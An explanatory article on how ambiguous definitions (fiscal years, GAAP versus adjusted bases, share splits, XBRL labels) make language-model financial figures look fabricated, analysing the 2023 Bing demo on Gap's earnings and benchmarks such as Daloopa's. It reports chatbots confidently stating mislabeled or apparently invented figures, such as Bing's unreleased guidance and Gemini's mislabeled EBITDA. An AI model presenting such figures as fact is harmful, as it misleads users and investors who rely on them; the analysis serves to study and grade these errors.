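# When an ambiguous definition makes a language model's figure look fabricated

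## What a figure must specify before it can be checked

When a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives a number that differs from the evaluator's answer, evaluators usually call it a "hallucination", meaning that the model made it up. Some of these numbers are made up, but others are correct under a different definition from the evaluator's. Most of the evidence on telling the two apart comes from finance, where companies publish their accounts and anyone can calculate the figure under each definition.

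"What was Nvidia's revenue in 2024?" has two correct answers because the company's fiscal year ends in late January. NVIDIA (2024) reported revenue of $60,922 million for fiscal 2024, which ended on January 28, 2024. NVIDIA (2025) reported more than twice as much, $130,497 million, for fiscal 2025, which ended on January 26, 2025. The first figure is the right one if "2024" means the company's fiscal year, but the second is a much better fit for the calendar year, because 338 of fiscal 2025's 364 days fell in 2024, compared with 28 days of fiscal 2024.

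An analyst writing in December 2024 might instead have used the "trailing twelve months" figure, which is the sum of the latest four reported quarters. At that date it was $113,269 million (the fiscal 2025 total, minus its final quarter, plus the final quarter of fiscal 2024).

### Seven things that fix a number

Seven things fully specify a reported number: the quantity, the entity and its level of consolidation, the period, the basis, the unit and scale, the version and, if someone computed the number from others, the formula. Nvidia's two releases show how most of these change the number.

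A figure must first specify which entity it covers. A consolidated figure covers a parent company and its subsidiaries, while a segment figure covers one part of the business. Nvidia's data center revenue for fiscal 2025 was $115.2 billion, but that is the wrong answer to a question about the whole company. The figure must also specify its period, which is the source of confusion in the opening example. A fiscal year is the twelve months a company uses for its annual accounts, and it need not end in December.

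The basis is the set of rules used to calculate the figure. GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles) is the US accounting standard. Non-GAAP or "adjusted" figures start from GAAP and leave out items that the company chooses. For fiscal 2024, Nvidia's net income was $29,760 million under GAAP and $32,312 million on its non-GAAP basis, which excludes stock-based pay, acquisition-related costs and gains on certain investments, among other things. Adjusted profit is usually higher, but in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 Nvidia's non-GAAP net income was slightly lower ($22,066 million against $22,091 million). Diluted earnings per share for that quarter were $0.89 on both bases, so a reader couldn't tell from that figure alone which basis a model had used.

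A figure must also specify its scale, which is easy to get wrong. The "60,922" in Nvidia's table, for example, is in millions of dollars.

A figure must specify which published version it comes from, because companies revise figures they have already published. NVIDIA reported diluted earnings per share for fiscal 2024 as $11.93 in February 2024 and as $1.19 in February 2025. Its profit for the year had not changed, but the company had split each share into ten in June 2024 and adjusted its past per-share figures to match. A restatement, in which a company replaces earlier figures with corrected ones, also produces two official figures for one period.

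To check a figure, a reader needs to know its formula. Nvidia computes free cash flow as operating cash flow minus purchases of property, equipment and intangible assets, and minus principal payments on them, which gives $26,947 million for fiscal 2024. A simpler definition that omits the principal payments gives $27,021 million. That difference is small, but the choice of formula can matter far more for ratios such as return on equity. Labeling a ratio as GAAP doesn't identify its formula. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2024) notes in its guide to the US disclosure rules that a ratio built only from GAAP figures does not count as a non-GAAP measure, so two people can calculate a ratio differently from GAAP figures and both stay within GAAP.

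Researchers who study ambiguous financial questions have drawn up similar lists. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such questions, sorts the ambiguity into five categories: period, metric definition, entity, filing version and recognition policy. The last covers choices such as reporting revenue gross or net, which belongs under "basis" above. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) uses fourteen dimensions, because answers to questions about mutual funds also depend on the investor's tax status and on which version of a tax rule applies.

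Yadav and colleagues call a dimension material when changing it moves the answer by more than the reporting tolerance, and they score only material dimensions. Nvidia's revenue is $60,922 million on both a GAAP and a non-GAAP basis, so a revenue answer doesn't need to state the basis. An answer about net income does, because the two bases differ by $2.6 billion.

### What XBRL records, and what it leaves out

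US public companies already attach most of this information to the numbers in their financial statements, using a software-readable format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). Each number is reported as a "fact", the basic unit of XBRL. *XBRL Essentials*, published by XBRL International, which maintains the standard, gives the example of Acme Inc. making a profit of $10m in 2013. The value is 10m, the concept is "Profit", and the context specifies the currency, the year and the company.

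The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which collects these filings, republishes the numbers in bulk in its *Financial Statement Data Sets*. A combination of eight fields identifies each number, and these fields match the list above fairly well.

| What must be fixed | Fields in the data sets | Entry for Nvidia's fiscal 2024 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Tag | The company's tag for revenue |
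| Basis | Taxonomy and its release | US GAAP |
| Entity and consolidation | Co-registrant; segments | Both empty: the consolidated company |
| Period | End date; length in quarters | January 31, 2024 (rounded to the month end); 4 |
| Unit and scale | Unit of measure | US dollars; the value is unscaled, so 60,922,000,000 |
| Version | Filing number | The annual report for fiscal 2024 |
| Formula | None | Not needed for revenue |

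Two of these entries depend on conventions that a reader could miss. An empty field can have a specific meaning. According to the SEC's technical guide for filers, a revenue fact with no country attached refers to global revenue. The taxonomy, the dictionary that defines the tags, also matters because accounting regimes reuse each other's words. XBRL International notes that "Profit" under UK GAAP and "Profit" under US GAAP are different concepts, so XBRL gives each a separate namespace.

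Even so, the opening ambiguity remains in the SEC's own systems. Filers mark each annual report with a fiscal year, which the SEC guide defines as the filer's own, so Nvidia's $130,497 million is labeled 2025. The SEC's programming interface, documented in *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, can instead sort facts by calendar year, choosing the period that fits best for each company. It then places the same $130,497 million in 2024. The SEC warns users to watch for the differing start and end dates. A model that uses one label and an evaluator who uses the other will disagree by a year, even though both have good data.

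XBRL also leaves out some figures and formulas. The data sets cover the primary financial statements, so they omit Nvidia's $32,312 million of adjusted net income, which appears in a reconciliation table in a press release. They also lack formulas for ratios. The SEC's *XBRL Glossary of Terms* defines calculation relationships as additive, so they can record that revenue minus costs gives gross profit, but not which denominator someone used to calculate a ratio from gross profit.

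The SEC's data only partly distinguishes versions of a figure. It keeps every number "as filed" and flags filings that the company later amended, but a share split doesn't count as an amendment. After a split, the same per-share figure can appear as $11.93 in one annual report and $1.19 in the next. Both entries are valid, and only the filing number distinguishes them.

Companies can also define their own tags where the standard dictionary lacks one. This is hard to avoid, because accounting standards leave companies some freedom over what they report, but it makes filings harder to compare. For that reason, the SEC's *Staff Interpretations and FAQs Related to Interactive Data Disclosure* (2024) urges filers to avoid custom tables and axes wherever possible. The programmers' interface omits custom tags and any fact that covers less than the whole company, so segment figures must come from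 another source.

The largest gap is in the user's question, which lacks the XBRL tags that define the number in the filing.

### Four kinds of wrong number

An admissible reading is an interpretation a competent person could hold given only the question. Both years in the Nvidia example qualify. This term lets us separate the ways a number goes wrong. Here is a small income statement for an invented company, Harrow Tools.

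| Harrow Tools, fiscal 2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 400 |
| Cost of goods sold | 240 |
| Gross profit | 160 |
| Operating expenses (including 12 of stock-based pay and 8 of restructuring costs) | 100 |
| Operating profit (GAAP) | 60 |
| Adjusted operating profit (before stock-based pay and restructuring) | 80 |

Suppose a user asks for Harrow's operating profit in fiscal 2025, and the evaluator's answer is $60 million.

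A reply of "$93 million" from a model is a fabrication because it matches no source and no admissible reading. The figure does not appear in the statement, and adding back one or both charges gives $68 million, $72 million or $80 million.

"Operating profit was $80 million" is a silent reading, meaning that it is correct under one admissible reading but does not specify which. The interpretation is defensible, since companies and analysts often quote operating profit before charges like these. The fault is that the user cannot see which interpretation was used. "Operating profit was $60 million" is also a silent reading, even though it happens to agree with the evaluator.

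Adding the word "GAAP" makes the answer false. "GAAP operating profit was $80 million" is a mislabel, a real figure given the name of a different quantity. The $80 million is in Harrow's accounts, but its GAAP operating profit was $60 million. The answer is therefore wrong under any interpretation of the question, and anyone who relies on it will overstate GAAP operating profit by a third.

The last kind of error is a slip. Suppose a model computes GAAP operating profit as 400 − 240 − 100 and gets 70 instead of 60. The definition and inputs are right, but the subtraction is wrong. Copying from the wrong row or the wrong year is also a slip, and if the copied number ends up under the wrong name, the slip has produced a mislabel. An arithmetic slip can also look like a fabrication when the model shows only its final number, since 70 appears nowhere in the accounts.

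"Specification mismatch" is the broader term for a real figure that answers the question under a different definition from the evaluator's. Both of the $80 million answers are mismatches, but they deserve different treatment because the silent reading lacks a label and the mislabel has a wrong one. So not every mismatch is an innocent misunderstanding that a grader has punished too harshly. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* takes a similar position on companies' reporting, stating that an adjusted figure can mislead if it lacks an appropriate label and a clear description.

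Mislabels are also hard to catch. A common safeguard is a support check, which tests whether an answer agrees with the evidence available to the model. Yadav and colleagues point out that mislabeled figures tend to pass because the number is in the evidence. For example, a check that looks for "80" in Harrow's accounts will find it.

### How graders turn a number into a score

To score answers in bulk, evaluators write a reference answer for each question, which they treat as correct. They also need a tolerance, which is how far a reply may differ from the reference and still count as correct. Some tolerance is unavoidable, since "$60.9 billion" is an acceptable way to give $60,922 million.

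But tolerance is a poor tool for handling definitions. A 1% tolerance around Nvidia's original diluted earnings per share of $11.93 would exclude, by less than a tenth of a cent, the basic figure of $12.05, which leaves out shares that employees and others could still obtain. A 10% tolerance would no longer separate GAAP net income from non-GAAP, which are about 9% apart. Tolerance can also hide errors. At 5%, a grader that accepted several readings would mistake the $70 million from Harrow's botched subtraction for operating profit before restructuring costs, which is $68 million. No reasonable tolerance would cover the gap between $60.9 billion and $130.5 billion. Some graders have the definitions written into their rules instead. The one in Wang and colleagues' benchmark allows for measurement differences and currency conversion but counts a mismatched fiscal year as wrong.

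Most financial benchmarks grade against one reference answer per question, even when the question has several admissible readings. Wang and colleagues object that this scoring cannot distinguish a model that worked out what the user wanted from one that guessed the common reading. They separate the default reading, which a non-expert would assume from the question alone, from the intended reading, which the asker had in mind. In the Nvidia case, suppose the reference is $60,922 million. A model that replies "$60.9 billion" gets full marks and one that replies "$130.5 billion" is marked as hallucinating, although neither mentioned a fiscal year. If the user wanted the calendar year, the grader has rewarded the less useful answer.

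## Bing's summary of Gap's earnings, February 2023

Microsoft launched a chatbot version of its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023 (Microsoft, *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call*, 2023). In the launch demonstration, the executive Yusuf Mehdi asked the chatbot for "key takeaways" from the latest earnings report of Gap, the clothing retailer, and then for a comparison with lululemon, which sells sportswear. Bing answered both requests confidently, but many of its figures were wrong. Current models are far more capable, but the case is still useful because Bing's answer, the companies' accounts and the critics' corrections are all public.

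In the blog post *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), which the AI Incident Database has republished, independent AI researcher Dmitri Brereton checked Bing's answers. Brereton concluded that Bing had made up several of the figures. But some of those figures match real ones, and some of the critics' corrections were wrong.

### Bing's figures against Gap's

On November 17, Gap Inc. (2022) reported its results for the third quarter of fiscal 2022, which ended on October 29. It gave both reported (GAAP) and adjusted profit figures. The adjusted figures leave out two unusual items: $53 million of impairment charges (write-downs of assets that have lost value) from closing the Yeezy Gap business, and an $83 million gain on the sale of a distribution center in the UK.

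| Item | Bing | Gap, reported | Gap, adjusted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | $4.04 billion, up 2% | None | Correct |
| Comparable sales | Up 1% | Up 1% | None | Correct |
| Gross margin | 37.4%, "adjusted" | 37.4% | 38.7% | Mislabel |
| Fall in merchandise margin | 370 basis points | 480 basis points | 370 basis points | Correct as adjusted |
| Operating margin | 5.9%, "adjusted" | 4.6% | 3.9% | Matches neither |
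| Diluted earnings per share | $0.42, "adjusted" | $0.77 | $0.71 | Matches neither |
| Cash and cash equivalents | $1.4 billion | $679 million | None | Wrong |
| Inventory | $1.9 billion | $3.04 billion | None | Wrong |
| Sales growth, fiscal 2022 | Low double digits | No full-year forecast | None | Wrong |
| Operating margin, fiscal 2022 | About 7% | No forecast | None | Not in the release |
| Earnings per share, fiscal 2022 | $1.60 to $1.75 | No forecast | None | Not in the release |

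The cash and inventory figures come from Bing's comparison table, which CNBC's *Microsoft's Bing AI made several factual errors in last week's launch demo* reproduced. The other figures come from the written summary that Brereton quotes.

Bing clearly mislabeled the 37.4% gross margin. It described the figure as adjusted for the Yeezy Gap charges, but 37.4% is the reported margin, before that adjustment. In the same sentence, Bing said merchandise margin fell 370 basis points (3.7 percentage points) without noting that this figure was adjusted.

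Bing's summary also said that Gap had reaffirmed its full-year guidance, or forecast for its own results, but Gap had not. The only sales forecast in Gap's release was that fourth-quarter sales could fall by a mid-single-digit percentage. Growth in the low double digits for the whole year was out of reach by then. Gap had sold $11.4 billion in the first three quarters, so 10% growth on the previous year's $16.7 billion would have required about $7.0 billion in the fourth, compared with $4.5 billion in the same quarter a year earlier.

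### Where the 5.9% could have come from

Gap published a reconciliation, the table that US disclosure rules require when a company presents adjusted figures. It shows line by line how the company calculated the adjusted figures from the reported ones.

| | Operating income ($ million) | Share of net sales | Diluted earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 186 | 4.6% | $0.77 |
| Remove the gain on the building | −83 | −2.1% | −$0.18 |
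| Add back the Yeezy Gap charges | +53 | +1.3% | +$0.12 |
| Adjusted | 156 | 3.9% | $0.71 |

The percentages appear to add up to 3.8% because Gap rounds each line separately. Dividing $156 million by net sales of $4,039 million gives 3.86%.

A single addition using Gap's figures produces Bing's 5.9%. Adding back the Yeezy Gap charges without subtracting the gain on the building gives operating income of $239 million, which is 5.9% of sales. Adding the 4.6% and the 1.3% in Gap's table gives the same percentage. Brereton called the 5.9% "completely made up" on the grounds that it appears nowhere in the document.

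This calculation also fits Bing's description of the margin as adjusted for "impairment charges and restructuring costs". Gap's reconciliation has an impairment line but no restructuring line, so applying that description literally gives 5.9%. A margin picked at random between 2% and 8%, to one decimal place, would have less than a 2% chance of being 5.9%. The calculation is therefore a plausible source of Bing's figure, although Bing showed no working and the match could be a coincidence.

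Even if Bing calculated it this way, 5.9% was a bad answer. It leaves out an unusual cost but keeps a larger unusual gain, so it makes the quarter look better than either of Gap's own margins does. A reader who sees "adjusted operating margin" in a summary of Gap's results will also assume that the adjustment is Gap's. The error is most likely a specification mismatch with a misleading label, which is serious but different from inventing a number.

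The $0.42 of earnings per share is harder to explain, because none of the following adjustments produces it. Adding back only the impairment charges gives $0.89, and removing only the gain gives $0.59. Bing's label also mentioned "tax impacts", and Gap did have an unusual tax benefit that quarter, worth about $0.31 per share on the reported basis and $0.33 on the adjusted one. Removing that benefit leaves $0.46 and $0.38 respectively.

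One can get a match by picking a tax rate to fit. Gap's pre-tax income was $168 million, or $221 million with the impairment charges added back, and taxing the $221 million at about 30% would leave $0.42 per share. But Gap's release contains no such rate for the quarter, and other rates would give almost any figure below $0.60. The 5.9% calculation is more convincing because every number in it comes from the release.

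### Mistakes in the corrections

Brereton was right that 37.4% was the unadjusted gross margin, but made the same kind of mistake when correcting Bing's figure for the merchandise margin. Brereton said this margin fell by 480 basis points after adjusting for the impairment charges. Gap's release gives 480 as the reported fall and 370 as the adjusted one. Bing had used the adjusted figure, which Brereton replaced with the reported one.

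The direction alone shows the error, since removing a charge can't make a fall in margin bigger. The other figures in the release confirm it. Gap's gross margin depends on its merchandise margin and on its costs for rent, occupancy and depreciation. As reported, a loss of 480 basis points on merchandise and a gain of 10 on those costs give a fall of 470, from 42.1% to 37.4%. After adjustment, a loss of 370 and a gain of 50 give a fall of 320, from 41.9% to 38.7%.

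Brereton's description of the operating margin has a related problem. It gives 4.6% as the margin including impairment and 3.9% as the margin excluding it. Both figures are Gap's, but excluding only the impairment charges would raise the margin to 5.9%, the figure Brereton had just rejected. The 3.9% is lower than the reported 4.6% only because Gap also excluded the gain on the building.

Nicholas Gordon (2023) wrote in a Fortune article, *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, that Bing had forecast low-double-digit growth for the coming quarter. But Bing's sentence was about the full year, while the decline Gap expected was for the quarter. The article compared the two forecasts as if they covered the same months.

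Brereton and Fortune also disagreed about lululemon's operating margin, which Bing had put at 20.7%. Brereton corrected it to 19%, while Gordon wrote in Fortune that the earnings report showed an adjusted margin of 19.4%. Brereton was right, because the release that lululemon (2022) published on December 8 gives an operating margin of 19.0% for the third quarter of fiscal 2022. The 19.4% is the adjusted margin for the same quarter of fiscal 2021, which the release includes for comparison. That figure excludes costs of buying MIRROR, a home fitness company, and lululemon made no adjustment to the 2022 quarter.

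CNBC made the same mistake with earnings per share. It correctly gave diluted earnings of $2.00 but added adjusted earnings of $1.62, which also belong to the 2021 quarter. Fortune and CNBC were checking someone else's figures against the right document, but both took a real number from the wrong column. They probably expected an adjusted figure for the current quarter, and the only one on the page was from a year earlier.

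One of Brereton's examples from outside finance involves a similar confusion. Bing had listed a "short cord length of 16 feet" among the drawbacks of a handheld vacuum cleaner, and Brereton objected that the vacuum had no cord. A note in the post acknowledges that there is also a corded version with the same name. Simon Willison, a software developer whose blog had repeated the charge, added an apology to Bing after learning that the corded model does have a 16-foot cord. Bing's answer was still false for the product it described, because the page it cited was about the cordless model.

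### Searching other releases for the missing figures

Brereton left open the possibility that Bing had taken its guidance figures from a separate document. Gap's guidance from other times is the obvious place to look. Gap raised its fiscal 2021 forecast in May 2021 and again in August, then cut it in November after supply problems (Gap Inc., 2021). In March 2022, Gap issued its earnings forecast for fiscal 2022 (Gap Inc., 2022), and FashionUnited reported the accompanying sales and margin forecasts.

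| Guidance | Fiscal year | Sales growth | Operating margin | Reported earnings per share | Adjusted earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's summary | 2022 | Low double digits | About 7% | $1.60 to $1.75, basis not stated | |
| Gap, May 2021 | 2021 | Low to mid twenties | About 6% on both bases | $1.55 to $1.70 | $1.60 to $1.75 |
| Gap, August 2021 | 2021 | About 30% | About 7.0% reported, 7.5% adjusted | $1.90 to $2.05 | $2.10 to $2.25 |
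| Gap, November 2021 | 2021 | About 20% | About 4.5% reported, 5% adjusted | $0.45 to $0.60 | $1.25 to $1.40 |
| Gap, March 2022 | 2022 | Low single digits | 6.3% to 6.8% | $1.95 to $2.15 | $1.85 to $2.05 |

Bing's earnings range is identical to Gap's adjusted guidance from May 2021. Its margin of about 7% matches Gap's reported guidance from August 2021, but Gap had replaced the earnings range by then. None of these forecasts had sales growth in the low double digits. If Bing took its guidance from Gap's releases, it combined at least two of them and got the sales figure from somewhere else.

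The match on the earnings range looks stronger than it is. All six of Gap's ranges for fiscal 2021 are 15 cents wide and start on a multiple of five cents. Forty-one such ranges start between $0.40 and $2.40, so a range made up in Gap's usual style would have about a one in seven chance of matching one of the six.

The results for lululemon are also mixed. For the second quarter of fiscal 2021, lululemon (2021) reported adjusted diluted earnings of $1.65 per share, the figure that Bing gave for the third quarter of fiscal 2022. But the adjusted operating margin in the 2021 quarter was 20.6%, against Bing's 20.7%, and the gross margin was 58.1%, against Bing's 58.7%. A program copying from the 2021 release would have got both margins right. Their closeness is also weak evidence that Bing used the release, because lululemon's gross margin stays within a narrow range (it was 57.2% in the next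 quarter and 55.9% a year after that).

Bing's figures don't match Gap's results for the same quarter one year earlier, so Bing doesn't seem to have made the mistake that two news outlets made with lululemon. In the third quarter of fiscal 2021, Gap's operating margin was 3.9% reported and 4.3% adjusted. It had a reported loss of $0.40 per share and adjusted earnings of $0.27 per share. Its inventory was $2.7 billion, far from Bing's $1.9 billion.

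Bing's $0.42 appears in a much older release, in which Gap Inc. (2018) reported diluted earnings of $0.42 per share for the first quarter of fiscal 2018. Apparel Views' *Gap sales up 10 per cent to $3.8 bn* adds that Gap ended that quarter with $1.4 billion in cash, cash equivalents and short-term investments. Bing's table also gave $1.4 billion, but for cash and cash equivalents alone. Bing's margins do not match that quarter's, however. Gap's operating margin was 6.1%, or 6.3% without the effect of a new accounting standard, and its gross margin was 37.7%.

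Two matches in one quarter are suggestive, but a search this wide will find some matches by chance. Suppose a retailer's quarterly earnings per share are spread evenly across a 60-cent range. Five years of results, reported and adjusted, give 40 figures, and there is about a one in two chance that at least one matches any given figure in that range. Gap's reported operating margin for the third quarter of fiscal 2021, for example, happened to equal its adjusted operating margin a year later, at 3.9%.

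### What a match can establish

"$1.60 to $1.75" was a real forecast for fiscal 2021, so the charge that the number exists nowhere is wrong. Bing's summary mislabeled it as guidance for fiscal 2022. The statement is still false, and an investor who relied on it would be no better off than if the number had been made up.

A match is much weaker evidence of how the number arose. Bing could search the web, so it may have retrieved an old release and missed the date. The underlying language model may have learned the figure during training and reproduced it without looking anything up, or it may have generated a plausible number that happened to be real. All three would produce the same sentence, but better handling of dates in search results would help with the first and do little for the other two.

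Gordon describes a CNN analysis that found Bing attributed answers to sources that did not contain the information, so Bing's citations can't establish whether it fabricated a figure.

Failing to find a match for a figure doesn't prove that it was fabricated. Bing's 58.7% gross margin for lululemon and its $1.9 billion of inventory for Gap match none of the figures compared here, so fabrication is the best working explanation for them. But the 5.9% operating margin would also have looked fabricated if nobody had tried the addition.

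The most direct evidence would be a log of the pages Bing retrieved and the text the model received before it answered. Microsoft's public statements included no such information. The company told Fortune that it expected mistakes during the preview period, and it said in a statement carried by ABC17 News that it had analyzed Brereton's findings to improve the product.

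## A 500-question chatbot test and how often ambiguity is to blame

Bing's demonstration involved only a few dozen figures. Daloopa, which sells financial data, ran a much larger test for *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval* (2025). It asked six chatbots the same 500 questions and attributed about half of their errors to ambiguity. That share is uncertain because Daloopa had no separate category for invented numbers.

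### How the test worked

Each question asked for one number that a company had published, such as the 2022 adjusted EBITDA of YDUQS, a Brazilian education company. (EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, a rough measure of operating profit.) Daloopa sampled the companies at random from a list of more than 4,000 and typed the questions into the chatbots' ordinary web apps. Each chatbot had one turn per question, so it couldn't ask what the user meant and then answer.

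Five of the chatbots had only their built-in search tools. The sixth was Claude Opus 4.1 with access to Daloopa's database through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for linking models to outside tools. Daloopa sells that access, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

| Chatbot | Exact match | Within 1% | Within 20% | Exact match where fiscal and calendar years differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
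| Claude Opus 4.1 with Daloopa's database | 91.6% | 94.7% | 97.2% | 88.2% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5 Thinking) | 64.2% | 76.2% | 89.5% | 42.4% |
| Grok 4 | 57.2% | 70.3% | 84.7% | 40.6% |
| Perplexity Finance | 34.2% | – | 73.5% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% | 67.5% | 86.3% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.8% | – | 58% | 8.2% |

The test's design favored the chatbot connected to Daloopa's database. For the YDUQS question, the expected answer and the connected chatbot's reply link to the same record in that database. The 91.6% therefore shows how well Claude could look up a figure in the database behind the answer key. The other chatbots had to find the right document themselves and had no access to Daloopa's labels.

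Exact matching is also strict. Daloopa counted Grok's answer to the YDUQS question, 1,459 million reais, as an error because the reference answer is 1,458.7 million. About a quarter of all errors fell into the rounding and formatting category, which also covers misplaced decimal points and wrong signs.

The scores for Claude without the database probably overstate how much it gained from tolerance. They rise from 31.4% to 67.5% at 1% tolerance, apparently the largest gain in the test, but the two percentages can't have the same denominator. Daloopa counted 159 refusals or non-answers from Claude, which leaves at most 341 correct answers out of 500, or 68.2%, but Claude's score at 20% tolerance is 86.3%. The tolerance scores probably leave out refusals. On the questions Claude attempted, its exact-match score was about 53% according to Daloopa, or 46% if all 159 refusals and non-answers are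 excluded. On that basis, the 1% tolerance added roughly 15 to 20 points, not 36.

The last column covers 170 companies whose fiscal year differs from the calendar year, as Nvidia's does. ChatGPT got 42.4% of these questions right, compared with about 75% of the other 330. That gap amounts to about 56 extra errors, but Daloopa put at most 41 of ChatGPT's errors, across all 500 questions, into its two classes for period mistakes. Some fiscal-year mix-ups may therefore be in another class, and these companies may also be harder for other reasons. Many are probably Japanese, since 87 of the 500 answers were in yen and Japanese companies often end their fiscal year in March. Their documents may be harder for a chatbot to find and read.

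### What Daloopa counted as ambiguity

Daloopa sorted the errors into five classes: ambiguous question handling, rounding or formatting, refusals, confusion of fiscal and calendar periods, and shifts to a neighboring period or to trailing twelve months. It defined ambiguous question handling as choosing an interpretation "not consistent with our labeling instructions". An error could fit that definition without anyone showing that the question was ambiguous or that the chatbot's interpretation was reasonable. Any invented number also had to go into one of the five classes, and ambiguous question handling was the natural place for it.

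The YDUQS question specified the company, year, adjusted basis, currency and scale, leaving little ambiguous. Gemini answered 1,543.9 million reais, about 6% too high, and Perplexity answered 1,107 million, about 24% too low. Daloopa attributed both answers to ambiguous question handling.

No obvious reading produces either number. The other chatbots' replies mention EBITDA of 1.33 billion before adjustments, adjusted EBITDA of 1,337 million for 2021, and about 1,145 million for the first nine months of 2022, but none of these matches. Gemini also described its figure of 1,543.9 million as adjusted EBITDA for the year ending December 31, 2022, so the figure would be mislabeled even if it appeared elsewhere in the accounts. Fabrication is the better working explanation for both numbers.

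Claude without the database gave a more useful reply to the same question. It answered 1.33 billion, but said that this appeared to be the reported figure and that it couldn't find the adjusted one. Exact-match scoring gave this reply a zero, the same score as Gemini's confident answer of 1,543.9 million.

The class is also very uneven across chatbots. The exact-match scores imply 1,548 errors in total, of which Daloopa counted 763 as ambiguous.

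| Chatbot | Errors | Counted as ambiguous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 441 | 351 | 80% |
| Perplexity Finance | 329 | 180 | 55% |
| Grok 4 | 214 | 85 | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 179 | 62 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with Daloopa's database | 42 | 12 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 343 | 73 | 21% |

Gemini accounts for almost half of the ambiguous cases. Without it, the overall share falls from 49% to 37%. All six chatbots answered the same questions, so the wording can't by itself explain why Gemini had 351 ambiguous errors and ChatGPT had 62. The nearly sixfold difference suggests that Gemini often failed to find the figure at all, though ChatGPT may have been better at guessing the usual reading.

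The share also depends on which errors one counts. Fiscal-year mix-ups are a standard kind of specification mismatch, and adding Daloopa's two period classes raises the share to about 60%. If one instead leaves out refusals and rounding, the ambiguous class alone makes up about 80% of the remaining errors.

### Daloopa's follow-up and the labels in its database

Two Daloopa employees, Kim and Huang (2026), published a more careful error count in *FinRetrieval*. They wrote 500 new questions and used images of the source documents to settle details such as whether a figure covered three months or a full year. They gave the questions to AI agents, which are models that can carry out a series of searches, and traced the cause of each of the 524 wrong answers from agents with access to the database.

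They blamed the agents for 501 of these errors. In 213 of those (43%), the agent used the wrong period, and in 83 (17%) it used the wrong data series, such as gross production instead of net. The most accurate agent, a version of Claude Opus 4.5, got 90.8% of the questions right, and 29 of its 46 errors were period mistakes.

Many of the period mistakes came from an undocumented convention. The database names a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it starts, so April 2022 to March 2023 is "2022FY". For a clear question about the year ended March 2023, an agent requested "2023FY" and received the next year's figure. An agent that reports this figure as the one for the year ended March 2023 has mislabeled a real number because the database's label was ambiguous. Kim and Huang suggest that documenting the convention would prevent many of these errors without any change to the models.

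The same convention makes one of the 2025 results hard to judge. Daloopa asked for the overseas building backlog of Hazama Ando, a Japanese construction company, at the end of fiscal 2022. The reference answer was 10,969 million yen. ChatGPT and Grok both answered 14,569 million, which Daloopa described as the fiscal 2023 value. But Grok dated its figure March 31, 2023 and called that year fiscal 2022, which matches Daloopa's start-year convention.

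If the start-year convention applies to this record, the reference answer of 10,969 million yen is the March 2023 figure, and Grok put that date on a number from a year later. If the record is labeled by end year, the reference answer is from March 2022, and Grok named the right year for its number. The error label doesn't show which is correct, but Hazama Ando's accounts would. Gemini answered the same question with 144,385 million yen, 13 times the reference answer. Daloopa called this a misinterpretation but didn't say what Gemini thought the question meant.

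Reference answers can also be wrong. Kim and Huang traced 22 of the 524 failures to faults in Daloopa's data, including mislabeled series. Primer, a competing vendor, disputes three more answers in *From 90% to 100%* (2026). The disputes concern the fiscal period of a Planet Labs forecast, whether Ferguson reported a tax item in pounds or dollars, and whether Winnebago's dealer inventory should include both towable and motorized vehicles. Primer has its own product to sell, and it reports a perfect score on 289 of the questions after judging the disagreements itself, but all three disputes are about definitions.

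### Error rates when the model has the document

In a test like Daloopa's from 2025, a chatbot can fail by misreading the question or by never finding the right page. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the second problem. They hid numbers in sentences from companies' annual reports and asked models to restore them using the report's tables and the neighboring sentences. This context largely settles which definition applies. The researchers also kept only numbers that three models agreed were recoverable and told each model whether to give a percentage or an amount.

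Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of the 2,406 numbers in the main test. Gemini 2.5 Pro restored 91.9%, although it had scored only 11.8% in Daloopa's test. The two tests are only roughly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues accepted rounded answers and supplied the text. The result does show that Gemini could usually give the right figure when it had both the page and the definition, but not which of the two was missing in Daloopa's test.

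Some of the remaining errors may come from flawed test items. In a pilot, human experts judged that 11 of the 287 numbers that all three models had approved (3.8%) could not be worked out from the context. That rate is close to Claude Sonnet 4's error rate of 4.4% in the main test.

Zhang and colleagues call all these errors hallucinations, but many have a traceable cause. Correcting mistakes of scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million", would raise Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. In another case, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had to work out what a property fund had paid for its 90% stake in a venture that bought a shopping center. Both took 90% of the purchase price and got $55.9 million. The right answer was $20.2 million, because a mortgage had covered much of the price. The models calculated the $55.9 million rather than making it up, but no reasonable definition of what the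 fund paid would make it correct.

Marcelo Farr and three colleagues studied 5,000 annual reports and also found that the model rarely invented figures. Lugo reports in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* that the model's error rate was 18.24% with plain-text filings and 9.19% with XBRL data. Hallucination rates stayed below 2% when the model had the filing. If that is a share of all answers, invention caused at most about a fifth of the errors with XBRL and a ninth with plain text. The more common mistakes were picking the wrong figure, confusing line items and misreading the scale. These mistakes involve real figures and can happen even when the question is unambiguous.

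### Two tests with broader error categories

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about SEC filings. When the questions covered several years of one company's filings, 5.03% of errors came from using the wrong period and 35.38% from misunderstanding the intent of the question. The researchers explain that models often summarized each year when the question asked for a trend, so errors of intent don't necessarily reflect ambiguity. Answering about the wrong metric, which is closer to a specification mismatch, is a separate category.

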